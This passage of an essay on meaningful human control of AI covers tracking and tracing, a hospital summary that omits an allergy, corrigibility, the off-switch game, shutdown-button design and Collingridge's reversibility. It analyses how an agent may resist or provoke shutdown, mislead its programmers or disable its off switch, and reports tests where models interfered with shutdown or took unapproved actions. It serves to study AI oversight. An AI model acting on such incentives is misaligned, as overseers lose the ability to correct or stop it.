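A belief that passes both tests "tracks" the fact, as the mercury in a thermometer tracks the temperature of a room.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the same failure in a machine with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It classified new pictures correctly, but only because it was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures and not in the husky ones. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. To track wolves, the program would have to identify both animals correctly against snow, grass and many other backgrounds. A good record therefore does not prove that a system tracks the right thing, because the test cases may share the same accidental pattern as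 the training cases. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not demand perfection, since they accept systems that work by probabilities and let the required reliability depend on the purpose.

### Tracking and tracing

Their account turns these ideas into two conditions, both of them necessary for meaningful human control.

The **tracking** condition requires a system to respond "demonstrably and verifiably" to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and machinery lie between people and the outcome. The system must also track the facts. For example, a targeting system should detect any children present and, if their presence is a reason for the commander to call off the attack, change its behaviour accordingly.

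"System" here includes the people, rules and surroundings as well as the machine. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be part of a system that meets the condition, if it drives only in lanes that cyclists cannot enter. The relevant reasons may also be those of someone other than the operator. A car should obey traffic laws that legislators made for good reasons, even if its passenger is in a hurry.

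Under the **tracing** condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may fairly hold her to account for those effects. The name comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car when he crashes. His responsibility traces back to his choice to drink, knowing that he would drive.

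The same person needs to meet both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that only the commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use, so there is a responsibility gap.

Neither condition includes a "human in the loop", a person who has to approve or can interrupt what the machine does. Having such a person is not enough for control, because she may have too little information, her job may amount to "pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on", or she may control only a minor step.

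Roorda argues on legal grounds that commanders can control an autonomous weapon without supervising the attack itself, provided they follow proper targeting procedures, such as NATO's, before they launch it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who discuss this argument, agree that control can work at a distance but doubt that existing procedures ensure it. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to assess first, including the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, how quickly staff could deactivate it, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. A general who is ordered to assess all this may still be unable to do it.

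Control in this sense also does not guarantee good behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a commander has meaningful control over a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war if she knowingly uses it to carry out an unlawful attack. The attack is a crime for which she is clearly responsible.

### A summary that leaves out an allergy

Suppose a hospital tests a general-purpose model for summarising patients' notes, finds that the summaries list every allergy, and adopts it. The developer then updates the model to write more concisely, and the new version leaves out allergies that were rare in its training data. A patient arriving for an operation has an allergy to chlorhexidine, a common antiseptic, recorded in her notes, but the summary omits it. The doctor, who is short of time, reads only the summary and uses the antiseptic, and the patient goes into shock.

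The model still passes one of Nozick's tests, because if the patient had no allergies, the summary would list none. It fails the other, because if she had an allergy, the summary would list it only if it was common. The hospital could easily miss this failure, because if two of its 500 test notes contained a rare allergy, a model that left out both would still get 99.6% of the summaries right. The old version may not have tracked allergies either. Perhaps it just copied whatever was under the heading "Allergies", much as the wolf program relied on snow, and would have missed an allergy that a nurse mentioned halfway through a paragraph.

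The updated model does respond to some people's reasons. The developer wanted shorter summaries and got them. The hospital wanted to save doctors' time without losing anything important, but the summaries only saved time. The doctor had a reason to avoid the antiseptic, which was that it would harm this patient, but that reason had no effect on the summary.

Responsibility is just as scattered:

| Party | What it understands | What it accepts responsibility for |
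|---|---|---|
| Developer | The update shortens text and may drop details, but not that doctors rely on summaries to find allergies | The general quality of the model, but not its medical use |
| Hospital | How doctors use the summaries, but only the old version's abilities | Choosing a suitable product |
| Doctor | The patient's condition and the treatment, but not that the summary is incomplete | Treating the patient safely |

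In this case, nobody both understands the updated model and accepts responsibility for its effects on patients. Whether anyone is in a position to do both depends on what each party could have found out.

It also depends on what it means to answer for harm. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) distinguishes being open to blame ("accountability"), being able to explain a decision ("answerability") and having made a decision that expresses one's own values ("attributability"). In one example, a personnel manager rejects an applicant on the advice of an accredited program that, unknown to him, is biased against Black women. He had good reason to trust the program, cannot explain its advice and does not share its bias, so he is not responsible in any of these senses. The doctor is in a similar position if she had good reason to rely on the summary. She can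 explain why she used the antiseptic, but not why the summary omitted the allergy.

If the hospital blamed her anyway, it would be using her as a "moral crumple zone", a term taken from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. David Abbink, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, warns of this in the university's *Ensuring that humans don’t become a machine's moral crumple zone*. He thinks users should have a realistic chance to intervene and the right level of responsibility.

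Responsibility may instead lie with the hospital or the developer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a pilot who has to rely on an automatic collision-avoidance system. Before he flies, he should check, or have someone check, that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do, and the designers should not make this check unduly difficult. By the same reasoning, the harm traces back to the hospital if the developer announced the update and the hospital did not test it. It traces back to the developer if the developer replaced the model without telling anyone, because the hospital then had no opportunity to check.

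Both verdicts assume that a test could have revealed the omission. If even a careful test would have missed it, everyone may have acted reasonably, and there may be a real gap in responsibility. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues point out in *Research handbook on meaningful human control of artificial intelligence systems* that a model's opacity can also hide the parts that many people played in a malfunction. The developer's engineers may be unable to say which change to the training made the model omit the allergies.

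The hospital can do much to prevent such harm without understanding the model better. It could copy the allergy list from the patient's record to the top of the page, so the list never passes through the model. The model would be as unreliable as before, but the system as a whole would track the doctor's reason, like the car in its separate lane. The hospital could also appoint a pharmacist to test each new version, with authority to refuse it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that tracing is meant to ensure that some people are able and motivated to prevent harm, not only to identify someone to blame afterwards.

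### How much understanding the account requires

This account seems at first to answer the argument that ignorance undermines control. Whether a system tracks reasons is a fact about the system and does not depend on what anyone foresaw. If a summariser reliably reported every allergy in the notes, it would track the doctor's reasons even for an allergy that nobody at the developer had heard of. People often rely on one another in this way, as when a hospital trusts a new nurse without giving her a list of every situation she might meet.

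But ignorance is a problem for both conditions. Tracking has to hold even in cases nobody has listed, and someone has to be able to demonstrate that it does. The hospital can test only the cases it thinks of or has records of, and the wolf program shows how misleading such tests can be. Users of a general-purpose model also keep adding new kinds of case. The hospital may therefore be unable to tell whether its system meets the tracking condition, even if it does. Tracing requires a person who understands what the system can do. That understanding is difficult even for a developer to gain if abilities appear unexpectedly in training, and harder still for a hospital whose supplier keeps replacing the model.

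How much this weakens the account depends on how much a person has to understand. Kozlovski notes that the account's proponents deliberately leave the required level of understanding open, so that it can vary with the setting. Knowing how a system typically behaves might be enough, or a person might need expert knowledge of its inner workings. On the stricter reading, probably nobody has meaningful control over a large language model.

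The weaker reading is more plausible, since people hold drivers responsible without expecting them to understand engines. It also recognizes that knowing a model's limits can be enough. A pharmacist who knows that a model's summaries sometimes omit details, and so never relies on them for allergies, understands enough for that purpose even if she cannot predict which details will be missing. However, she can guard only against kinds of failure that someone has already noticed or suspected. The account shows that people can have meaningful control without detailed foresight, but not that they can have it without knowing what could go seriously wrong.

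### Objections to the account

One complaint is that the phrase "meaningful human control" means too many things. The philosopher Scott Robbins, whose analysis Liu and Xu summarise, examines each word separately. In the hospital, the "human" could be the doctor, the patient, the developer or a regulator. The "control" could be over the training data, the notes that go into the model or the summary that comes out. "Meaningful" could describe the quality of the control or the importance of what people control. A manager could give doctors an "edit" button and claim that the hospital has meaningful human control. Liu and Xu report that the term still has no universally accepted definition and that the United States has criticised it as subjective.

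Tracking and tracing partly answer this complaint, because they provide a test that the edit button can fail. They do not specify who should control what, but the hospital can, for example by requiring that doctors be able to rely on the allergy list. The complaint applies more strongly to the phrase "meaningful human control" used alone as a legal standard than to a specific requirement like this one.

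Requirements for meaningful human control must still specify which reasons a system should track. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, finds that the literature confuses motivating reasons with normative ones. A motivating reason is the belief and desire on which someone acts, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. If Alida takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes that it will rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. Veluwenkamp argues that systems should track normative reasons because theories of responsibility require people to do so. For example, a drug addict who acts on an irresistible craving has a motivating reason, but she lacks control because she cannot respond to her normative reasons to stop.

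In the hospital, a tired doctor may want the shortest summary possible, and the updated model serves that wish well. But the patient's allergy is a normative reason to include another line, whether or not the doctor wants to read it. A system that tracked only normative reasons, however, could become overbearing. Kozlovski gives the example of a gambler who tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but it is not obvious that the car should refuse.

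Veluwenkamp also doubts that tracking can show who is responsible. Several of the account's supporters have suggested that the people whose reasons a system tracks control it and are therefore responsible. But on some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, every normative reason is a reason for everyone. The patient's allergy is then equally a reason for the doctor, the hospital and the developer, so the summary's response to it does not show which of them is responsible.

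Veluwenkamp describes three solutions. Supporters could reject such moral theories, though this would be a drawback because many people accept them. They could require the system to track motivating reasons, which always belong to a particular person, but they would then lose the support of the theories of responsibility they started from. Or they could use tracking only to determine whether the system behaves appropriately, and use tracing to determine who is responsible. Veluwenkamp finds this last solution the most plausible, and it fits the hospital case. The summary only has to respond to the allergy, no matter whose reason that is, but the hospital needs to know which person must make sure that it does.

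Kozlovski raises a different problem. Even if everyone agrees on which reasons count, those reasons sometimes do not settle what to do. The philosopher Joseph Raz described a person choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, but it would be odd to call them exactly equal and say that he might as well toss a coin.

Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, another supporter of the account, propose ranking reasons on a scale, so that a car lets its owner drive manually until that conflicts with a more distant reason, such as safety. Kozlovski objects that such a ranking may need a common unit that does not exist. Even when a program's recommendation comes with an explanation, such as that one patient should get an organ because of her age, the doctor still cannot say why that reason outweighed the reasons in favour of another patient.

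This limits what tracking can achieve, but the central judgement in the hospital case still holds. A short summary is more likely to be read, while a long one leaves less out, and there may be no single best length. But leaving out a dangerous allergy is wrong at any length. Reasons can therefore rule out some summaries without showing which of the rest is best. When several are acceptable, a person should choose one and be ready to defend the choice, rather than let a developer's default settle it unnoticed. Kozlovski mentions the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that people can commit themselves to one of several such options, but leaves adding it to the account to later research.

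The philosopher Sven Nyholm questions whether control is always good. People usually admire self-control, but control over another person can be domination. If some AI systems were persons, or came to have interests, keeping them under complete control might wrong them. This concern does not seem to apply when a hospital corrects a summarising program. If such systems arrive, tracking and tracing would still be easier to defend than total obedience, because a good colleague also responds to other people's reasons, and a hospital can answer for a nurse's work without dominating her. The objection does show that meaningful control needs a moral justification, which in the hospital is the protection of patients.

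### Reasons that never reach the system, and reasons that change

A system can respond only to reasons that reach it in some form. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, argue that reasons often fail to reach the system when people with less power do not get a fair hearing. Their example is NarxCare, an American program that scores patients' risk of opioid addiction. NarxCare is a predictive tool, not generative AI, but the same problem could arise with generative AI.

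According to research they cite, the score may rise if a patient travels far to reach a doctor or pharmacy, as many people in rural areas must. In one case, a hospital discharged a woman with endometriosis, a painful chronic disease, because of her high score, without letting her explain. It later turned out that her pet's medication had got into her record. Doctors also have trouble making their own reasons count. Although they are in the loop, the rules push them to follow the program, since they risk legal trouble or even their licences if they prescribe opioids to a patient with a high score.

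Pozzi and Santoni de Sio describe three ways patients' reasons can be lost. Clinicians may treat patients as mere sources of data. Patients whom clinicians repeatedly ignore may lose confidence in their ability to explain themselves, or may decide to keep quiet because they expect nobody to listen. Inviting patients to take part is therefore not enough. In the summarising example, a patient might tell a nurse that "the stuff they cleaned my arm with" once made her faint. If the nurse does not write it down, even a perfect summariser will leave it out.

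The evidence for these three mechanisms is uneven. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio cite studies in which clinicians declined to prescribe or cut conversations short after seeing a worrying score. Their claim that the score then leads patients to silence themselves is largely conjecture. *Privilege Under Review* (2026) argues that claims of such injustice in health AI need better evidence, and disputes the assumption that this injustice must conflict with meaningful human control. The practical point still holds, because missing information can prevent tracking whether or not anyone has treated the patient unjustly.

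Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, applies the argument to generative AI. Cao takes Pozzi and Santoni de Sio's work to imply that users lack meaningful control over a system that accepts only preferences the model can recognise, however often they type and click. Someone who asks for a picture of a cat in boots may get one in which the model's usual style determines everything else.

Cao also sees a difficulty that hardly arises with weapons or allergies. People who write or draw with a model often do not know at the start what they want. They find out by looking at what it produces, so there may be no fixed reason for it to track. Cao therefore proposes "dynamic-reflexive tracking", which has four conditions:

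- The person's reasons can form and change as the work goes on.
- She can consider these changes and accept or reject them, instead of simply drifting with the output.
- Her new reasons make a real difference to what comes next.
- She can reject the system's default direction and start on one it did not offer.

Cao also keeps a minimal version of tracing, which requires an identifiable person to understand what the AI contributed and be able to answer for the key choices.

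The requirement that reasons make a real difference guards against people who see a striking result and decide they meant it all along. As with Nozick's tests, the question is whether the work would have been different if the person's reasons had been. The requirement also explains what can be wrong with personalisation. A system that learns that a designer likes blue may keep offering blue, and each time she accepts, it gains more evidence that she likes it. Her past choices are then a proxy for her present reasons, like the snow in the wolf pictures, and the proxy fails when she has a reason to use red.

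Cao proposes these conditions as a standard for judging control but has not yet tested them as a way to measure it. An articulate person might explain choices well that she never really made, so Cao suggests that researchers compare people's accounts with their drafts and rejected outputs. Rejecting outputs may itself have little effect. A user can reject one picture after another and describe what she dislikes, yet the model may keep returning to its default style because her objections change the prompt but not the model.

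## Building AI systems that accept correction

Some researchers hope to keep control by building AI systems that defer to people, stopping or changing course when a user objects. People could then stop a system on suspicion alone, but a capable system might not let them.

### Why a system might resist correction

Engineers who find a bug in ordinary software can stop the program and change it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) is about AI systems capable enough to interfere with this. Suppose a company gives an AI agent the goal of freeing as much space on its servers as possible. The agent would free less space if an administrator switched it off or gave it a different goal, so it has a reason to prevent both, even if it can work out that its makers meant to give it another goal. The reason comes from its goal, so the agent doesn't need a survival instinct to resist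 being switched off.

Soares and colleagues call a system "corrigible" if it cooperates with attempts to correct it despite these incentives. Such a system must at least tolerate its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably help, and it must not deceive or manipulate them. If a safety measure such as an off switch breaks, the system should repair it or at least report the fault. The system must also remain correctable as it changes, and any systems it creates must be correctable too.

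Nayebi (2026) describes corrigibility as an alternative to specifying everything humans value. Corrigibility is attractive when consequences are uncertain, because a complete specification would have to cover harms nobody has thought of yet.

### The off-switch game

Russell proposes making the machine uncertain about what people want and having it treat their behaviour as evidence. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, analyses this idea as a game between a human and a robot. The robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or announce what it plans to do and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot aims to benefit the human but is unsure whether the action would.

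Suppose the storage agent now has this aim and is considering whether to delete a folder of old files. It gives a probability of 0.6 that the files are junk, in which case deleting them is worth +10 to the company. It gives a probability of 0.4 that someone needs them, in which case deleting them is worth −10. Its options have these expected values:

- Delete at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- Switch off: 0
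- Wait for an administrator who knows what the files are: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because the administrator blocks the deletion only if it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. They compare this to a theorem that free information never has a negative expected value for a rational decision-maker. A power cut caused by lightning would give the robot no such reason to wait, because lightning strikes whether or not the action is harmful.

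Real administrators make mistakes. Suppose this one decides wrongly with probability *e*, whether the files are junk or not. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.4 × *e* × (−10) = 6 − 10*e*

This is more than 2 only when *e* is below 0.4. If she decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth 1, and the agent does better by deleting the files without asking.

The machine's uncertainty about what people want therefore supports human control, but the machine has less reason to defer to people when they know little themselves. An administrator who does not know who uses the folder will make more wrong decisions, so the agent gains less by asking her. Building a machine that reasons this way does not fully answer the argument that ignorance undermines control.

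The calculation changes if people's mistakes all go in one direction. An administrator who approves every request allows all the useful deletions and all the harmful ones, so waiting for approval is worth 2, the same as acting at once. The agent then has no reason to ask, and any delay would make asking worse than acting. How often reviewers err, and in which direction, is an empirical question.

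Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err less when more is at stake. In their model, the human allows an action worth *U* with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means a more error-prone human. If β is 10, the human decides wrongly about 48% of the time when the action is worth 1 or −1, about 27% of the time at 10 or −10, and almost never at 100 or −100. The assumption is reasonable for familiar dangers, but the gravest harms from generative AI may be ones people have never seen, and people may miss those more often than small harms.

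Sometimes a machine clearly should not defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch, since she could hardly understand a problem with the car's driving, let alone respond to it properly.

### Machines that are too sure

A machine that learns more about what people want becomes less uncertain, and so has less reason to defer. Suppose the agent thinks the files are junk with probability *p*, and the administrator makes the wrong decision with probability *e*. Deleting the files at once is worth 20*p* − 10, and waiting for the administrator is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. When *p* is above one half, waiting is better only if *e* is below 1 − *p*, which means the administrator has to be wrong less often than the agent expects to be if it deletes the files itself.

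| Agent's confidence that the files are junk | Value of deleting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect administrator | Waiting is better if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

If the agent's confidence is justified, the company usually gets what it wants. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and others showing that a machine that acts on the preferences it infers from an imperfect human can serve her better than one that follows her literal instructions. But the agent can still do harm if the administrator knows something it does not, such as that a lawsuit filed this morning has made the old files evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that even a robot that knew a person's preferences exactly could choose disastrously because it lacked one fact.

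If developers keep the machine very uncertain about what people want, it becomes less useful. An agent with no idea which files people need cannot tell which deletions are worth proposing. In the calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. This is a problem for general-purpose agents, which have many possible actions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise interprets the original result as requiring "a fine balance" between too much certainty and too little.

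The game also assumes that the robot makes only one choice and can learn what the human wants only from her decision. An agent that could read the company's email might disable its off switch, learn from the email who uses the folder, and then decide for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call these assumptions an important limitation.

Another objection, which the researcher Ryan Carey has pressed, is that the machine's model of human preferences may be wrong. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that the files are junk when the evidence only justifies 60%, and the administrator errs 10% of the time. The agent calculates that deleting is worth 9 and waiting 8.5, so it deletes. In fact deleting is worth 2 and waiting 5, so the agent has bypassed the administrator when the company needed her judgment. An agent that is right about the files but wrongly believes that the administrator's decisions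 are no better than a coin toss makes the same mistake.

The error can also lie in how the machine learns what people want. Soares and colleagues imagine a machine that has to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is uncertain about what produces it. Its programmers expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The machine would have reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist being switched off to stop it drugging them, because its programmers mistakenly left it no uncertainty about whether satisfaction is the right goal. A developer could make a similar mistake with an AI companion by treating longer conversations as proof that users are better off.

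### The difficulty of specifying an off switch

It may seem easier to write acceptance of the off switch into the machine's goal. The philosopher Elliott Thornley is among those who argue that useful systems that do not resist shutdown are hard to specify. Soares and colleagues show why with a simple model, in which the agent acts, its programmers press a shutdown button or do not, and the agent acts again. They want a goal that meets five requirements:

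1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it does its ordinary work as well as it can.

An obvious design rewards the agent for its work if nobody presses the shutdown button and for shutting down if somebody does. The size of the second reward is hard to set. Suppose the work is worth 10 units and the programmers press the button half the time. By giving up 1 unit, the agent can mislead them into pressing it only 10% of the time or alarm them into pressing it 90% of the time.

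| Reward for shutting down | Work honestly | Mislead the programmers | Alarm the programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | **8.3** | 2.7 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

The agent does best by preventing its own shutdown if the reward for being shut down is low, and by provoking shutdown, perhaps by doing something harmful on purpose, if that reward is high. In this table, honest work is best only when the reward for shutdown matches the reward for working. The two may not stay matched, because the value of the agent's work changes with circumstances.

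Soares and colleagues therefore examine a formula that makes shutting down and continuing to run equally valuable to the agent. After a shutdown, the formula compensates the agent with the value it could have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The agent then shuts down when told to and will not give up anything to change the chance of a press. But the compensation has two bad side effects.

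Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machinery. It will not accept even a tiny inconvenience to make the machinery stop when someone presses the button, because the compensation cancels any loss from machines that keep running. The design therefore fails the fourth requirement.

The agent also gains from shutting itself down after bad news. Suppose it receives 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 from watching the coin. If it builds an arm that presses its shutdown button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, when the payoff is 10. The formula therefore also sets the compensation for a press at 10, so the agent gets 10 either way. An agent that cannot reach its button might do something destructive after every disappointment so that people press it.

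Even "shut down" is hard to define for an agent halfway through constructing a building. Stopping all the machinery at once might endanger people nearby, but taking down the unfinished structure safely could require parts of the agent to run for days.

None of the designs Soares and colleagues examined met all five requirements. Their results apply to agents that maximise the expected value of an explicit goal. Such an agent can resist being switched off without malice or a programming error, and a plausible remedy can give it new incentives to manipulate people. Developers do not write an explicit goal of this kind into a language model, so the results do not show that a chatbot will resist being switched off.

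### Accepting correction as a rule

One reply is that developers can train or require a system to accept correction whether or not it expects the correction to be right. Similarly, a bank clerk can hand over her keys when the manager asks without first estimating how often the manager is wrong.

If the storage agent is justifiably 99% sure and the administrator errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 8.9 and acting 9.8, so such a rule loses the company 0.9 on average. But if the agent is overconfident and should be only 60% sure, waiting is worth 5 and acting only 2. The rule therefore protects the company when nobody can check whether the agent's confidence is justified. This protection is worth more when mistakes do more harm. If deleting the wrong files lost the company 1,000 instead of 10, waiting would be far better than acting even if the agent were justifiably 99% sure.

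Soares and colleagues doubt that developers can simply add such rules to a system that would otherwise resist. If an agent gains by misleading its programmers, a penalty for deception gives it a reason to look for ways to mislead them that the penalty does not cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They want a system that never has an incentive to resist. Training might achieve this by shaping the system's behavior from the start, but a model might learn to accept correction only in situations that resemble its training, much as the program that sorted wolves from huskies had learned to detect snow.

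By late 2026, developers had begun to publish rules of this kind. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that Microsoft said in November 2025 it would put human control ahead of maximum capability. In September 2026 the company released a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct that bars its models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) adds that a model must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called the code a constitution of sorts for future models in an interview that appeared in Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

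Microsoft's 37-page draft code of conduct for AI models is meant to guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It therefore states what Microsoft intends, but is not evidence of how its current models behave.

Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude takes a similar position. Claude may disagree openly and refuse to help with something it considers wrong, but it should not use deception or sabotage to resist legitimate oversight. Accepting correction is therefore different from obeying orders. A malicious user could exploit all the abilities of a system that always obeys, but could do much less with one that only has to accept being stopped.

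In tests, models usually comply with shutdown, but in some artificial scenarios some have interfered with attempts to switch them off. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) also cites tests across several laboratories in which models took actions their operators had not approved during long simulated tasks. Uuk and colleagues' caution about artificial settings applies to compliance as well as resistance, since a model that accepts shutdown in a test may not do so in real use.

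### Steering a model from outside

Amo Alonso and Pavone propose controlling generative models with methods from control theory, the branch of engineering that made aircraft and power grids dependable. Engineers could not fully describe a jet engine mathematically, but they could measure a few important quantities while it ran and correct them through feedback. Amo Alonso and Pavone want to do the same with generative models, including their inner workings. This kind of control does not rely on the model being inclined to defer.

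They describe a model as four processes, each nested inside the next. When a customer asks a chatbot to book a flight, the model combines information from the words of her request. It repeats this through a stack of layers to choose the first word of its reply, then runs through the stack again for each further word. When the customer answers, the model starts a new reply. In principle, a controller can measure and correct something at each level.

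Within the layers, the controller works on activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. A "sensor" estimates some feature of the text, such as how negative it is, from the activations *h*:

ζ = *W*ᵀ*h* + *b*

Here ζ is the estimate, and engineers fit the weights *W* and the constant *b* in advance, using labelled examples. The operator then chooses an allowed range. If ζ is inside it, the controller does nothing. If ζ is above the maximum, the controller adds the smallest correction that brings it back:

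*u* = (ζ_max − ζ) *W* / ‖*W*‖²

For example, if the estimate is 0.8 and the maximum is 0.5, the correction lowers the estimate by exactly 0.3, without retraining the model. In Amo Alonso and Pavone's experiments, this method made text from the language model Llama-3-8B less negative while keeping it as natural as before. It also slowed down a simulated robot without making it fail more often.

The formula guarantees that the sensor's reading at that layer ends up in the allowed range, but the sensor may measure negativity incorrectly, and the formula does not control features that nobody thought to measure. People can therefore use the method to control a model without fully understanding it, though they still have to know which features matter.

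Amo Alonso and Pavone also describe a way to certify what people can get a model to do. An operator divides a feature, such as how formal a text is, into *Q* bands, and runs a number of sampled conversations to see which bands the model's replies reach. To find every band that such conversations reach with a probability of at least ε, and to be wrong about this with a probability of at most δ, she needs *J* conversations, where

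*J* ≥ max(*Q*, log(δ/*Q*) / log(1 − ε))

With ten bands and both ε and δ at 5%, this comes to 104 conversations. If none of them produces a very formal reply, she can be 95% confident that such replies occur in less than 5% of conversations of this kind.

A related test gave Gemma3-4B, a small language model, five rounds of feedback on its formality, starting from many different prompts. The outputs that feedback could reach from at least 90% of the starting prompts made up barely half of all possible outputs. This result measures the kind of limit that frustrates a user who keeps rejecting pictures while the model keeps returning to its default style.

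Amo Alonso and Pavone suggest that regulators could use such certificates alongside benchmarks, because a developer can tune a model to a fixed set of test questions, whereas a certificate states the conditions under which it can fail. Those conditions matter a lot for dangerous behaviour. If one conversation in 1,000 leads to a harmful answer, a sample of 104 conversations will miss it about 90% of the time. Attackers also choose their prompts deliberately rather than at random. The method is therefore better at showing that users can get a behaviour they want than at ruling out a harmful one.

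The guarantees also do not yet cover a whole system. Each certificate concerns a single feature, and engineers have so far designed the controllers for each level separately, so a correction at one level can disturb the controller at another. Amo Alonso and Pavone consider the outermost level, where the model interacts with the world, the hardest to govern. A person supervising an AI agent sees what it does and can send it new instructions, but cannot fully observe or predict how the world will respond. They argue that intervention at this level should be the last line of defence, because by then the inner processes have already produced an action. If the storage agent does not wait for approval, the administrator may object only after it has deleted the files.

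## Keeping decisions reversible and learning from use

If the company kept a copy of its files, an administrator who objects only after the storage agent has deleted them can still get them back. The copy helps whether or not the agent accepts correction, and nobody has to predict which files the agent will delete. Some writers on technology generalise from cases like this to argue that people can control a technology they do not understand if they can notice their mistakes and undo them without too much expense or harm.

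### Collingridge's remedy

To deal with his dilemma of control, Collingridge advised people to choose technologies they could later change their minds about. He did not think better forecasting would resolve the dilemma. As Genus and Stirling show, he wanted people to judge a decision by qualities they can already see when they make it, such as how much it would cost to reverse.

Suppose a school authority is considering a chatbot that tutors pupils in mathematics. It keeps its options open if it also keeps its textbooks and tries a second product, so that it does not depend on either chatbot. The decision has a low "control cost", Collingridge's term for the cost of correcting a mistaken decision, if teachers can return to their old lessons within a week. For cases where nobody can estimate the control cost in advance, he recommended options with low fixed costs. A one-term subscription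 is then better than a system the authority has paid to build, because there is less money to write off.

Collingridge also preferred decisions that tolerate error, where people can find and correct a mistake quickly and the mistake makes little difference to the final result. Using a chatbot to set practice exercises tolerates error better than using one to decide which pupils enter the advanced class.

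He distinguished how easily a particular error can be corrected, which he called corrigibility, from how easily society can redirect a whole technology. The supplier might correct a wrong explanation of fractions overnight, but schools that had let half their mathematics teachers go could not easily stop using chatbots.

He worried most about large technologies. He studied high-rise housing, nuclear power, irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle, and found that long lead times, big units, heavy investment and specialised infrastructure made mistakes slow and expensive to correct. Many small units are easier to change, but they give up economies of scale. This advice is awkward to apply to generative AI because the authority's subscription is small and easy to cancel, but the model behind it needed an enormous investment, and thousands of other buyers may depend on it too.

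Investment can also create the demand that seems to justify it. Collingridge described energy planners who built extra power stations in case demand grew. Consumers then used the cheap electricity, which confirmed the forecast. Something similar could happen in AI if companies that have built data centres put chatbots into more products to use the capacity.

Collingridge saw experts as part of the problem, because large organisations and governments commission their advice and tend to get optimistic answers. He wanted groups with different interests to share power, each with a veto. Genus and Stirling point out that he never explained how to identify everyone a technology affects, or how to make sure they have any influence.

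### What the option to withdraw is worth

A small calculation shows how much reversibility can matter. Suppose the school authority is planning for two years and gives the chatbot a 0.7 probability of being harmless, which would make it worth 10 a year. The authority gives a 0.3 probability that the chatbot is harmful because pupils let it do their thinking for them, which would make it worth −20 a year.

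If the authority signs a contract it cannot leave, each year is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1, so the two years are worth 2. If a year of use reveals whether the chatbot is harmful and the authority can then withdraw it, the first year is still worth 1, but the second is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, for a total of 8.

The authority could also wait a year. If the facts emerge without its pupils using the chatbot, perhaps from schools abroad, waiting is worth 0 + 7 = 7. If no facts emerge, the authority faces the same gamble a year later, and waiting is worth only 1.

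Now suppose a harmful chatbot does damage of 100 in its first year of full use, before teachers have learned to make up for it, and 20 a year after that. Releasing the chatbot everywhere and withdrawing it after a year if it proves harmful is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−100) + 7 = −16. A trial in a tenth of the schools has a tenth of the first year's gains and losses, so it is worth −2.3 + 7 = 4.7.

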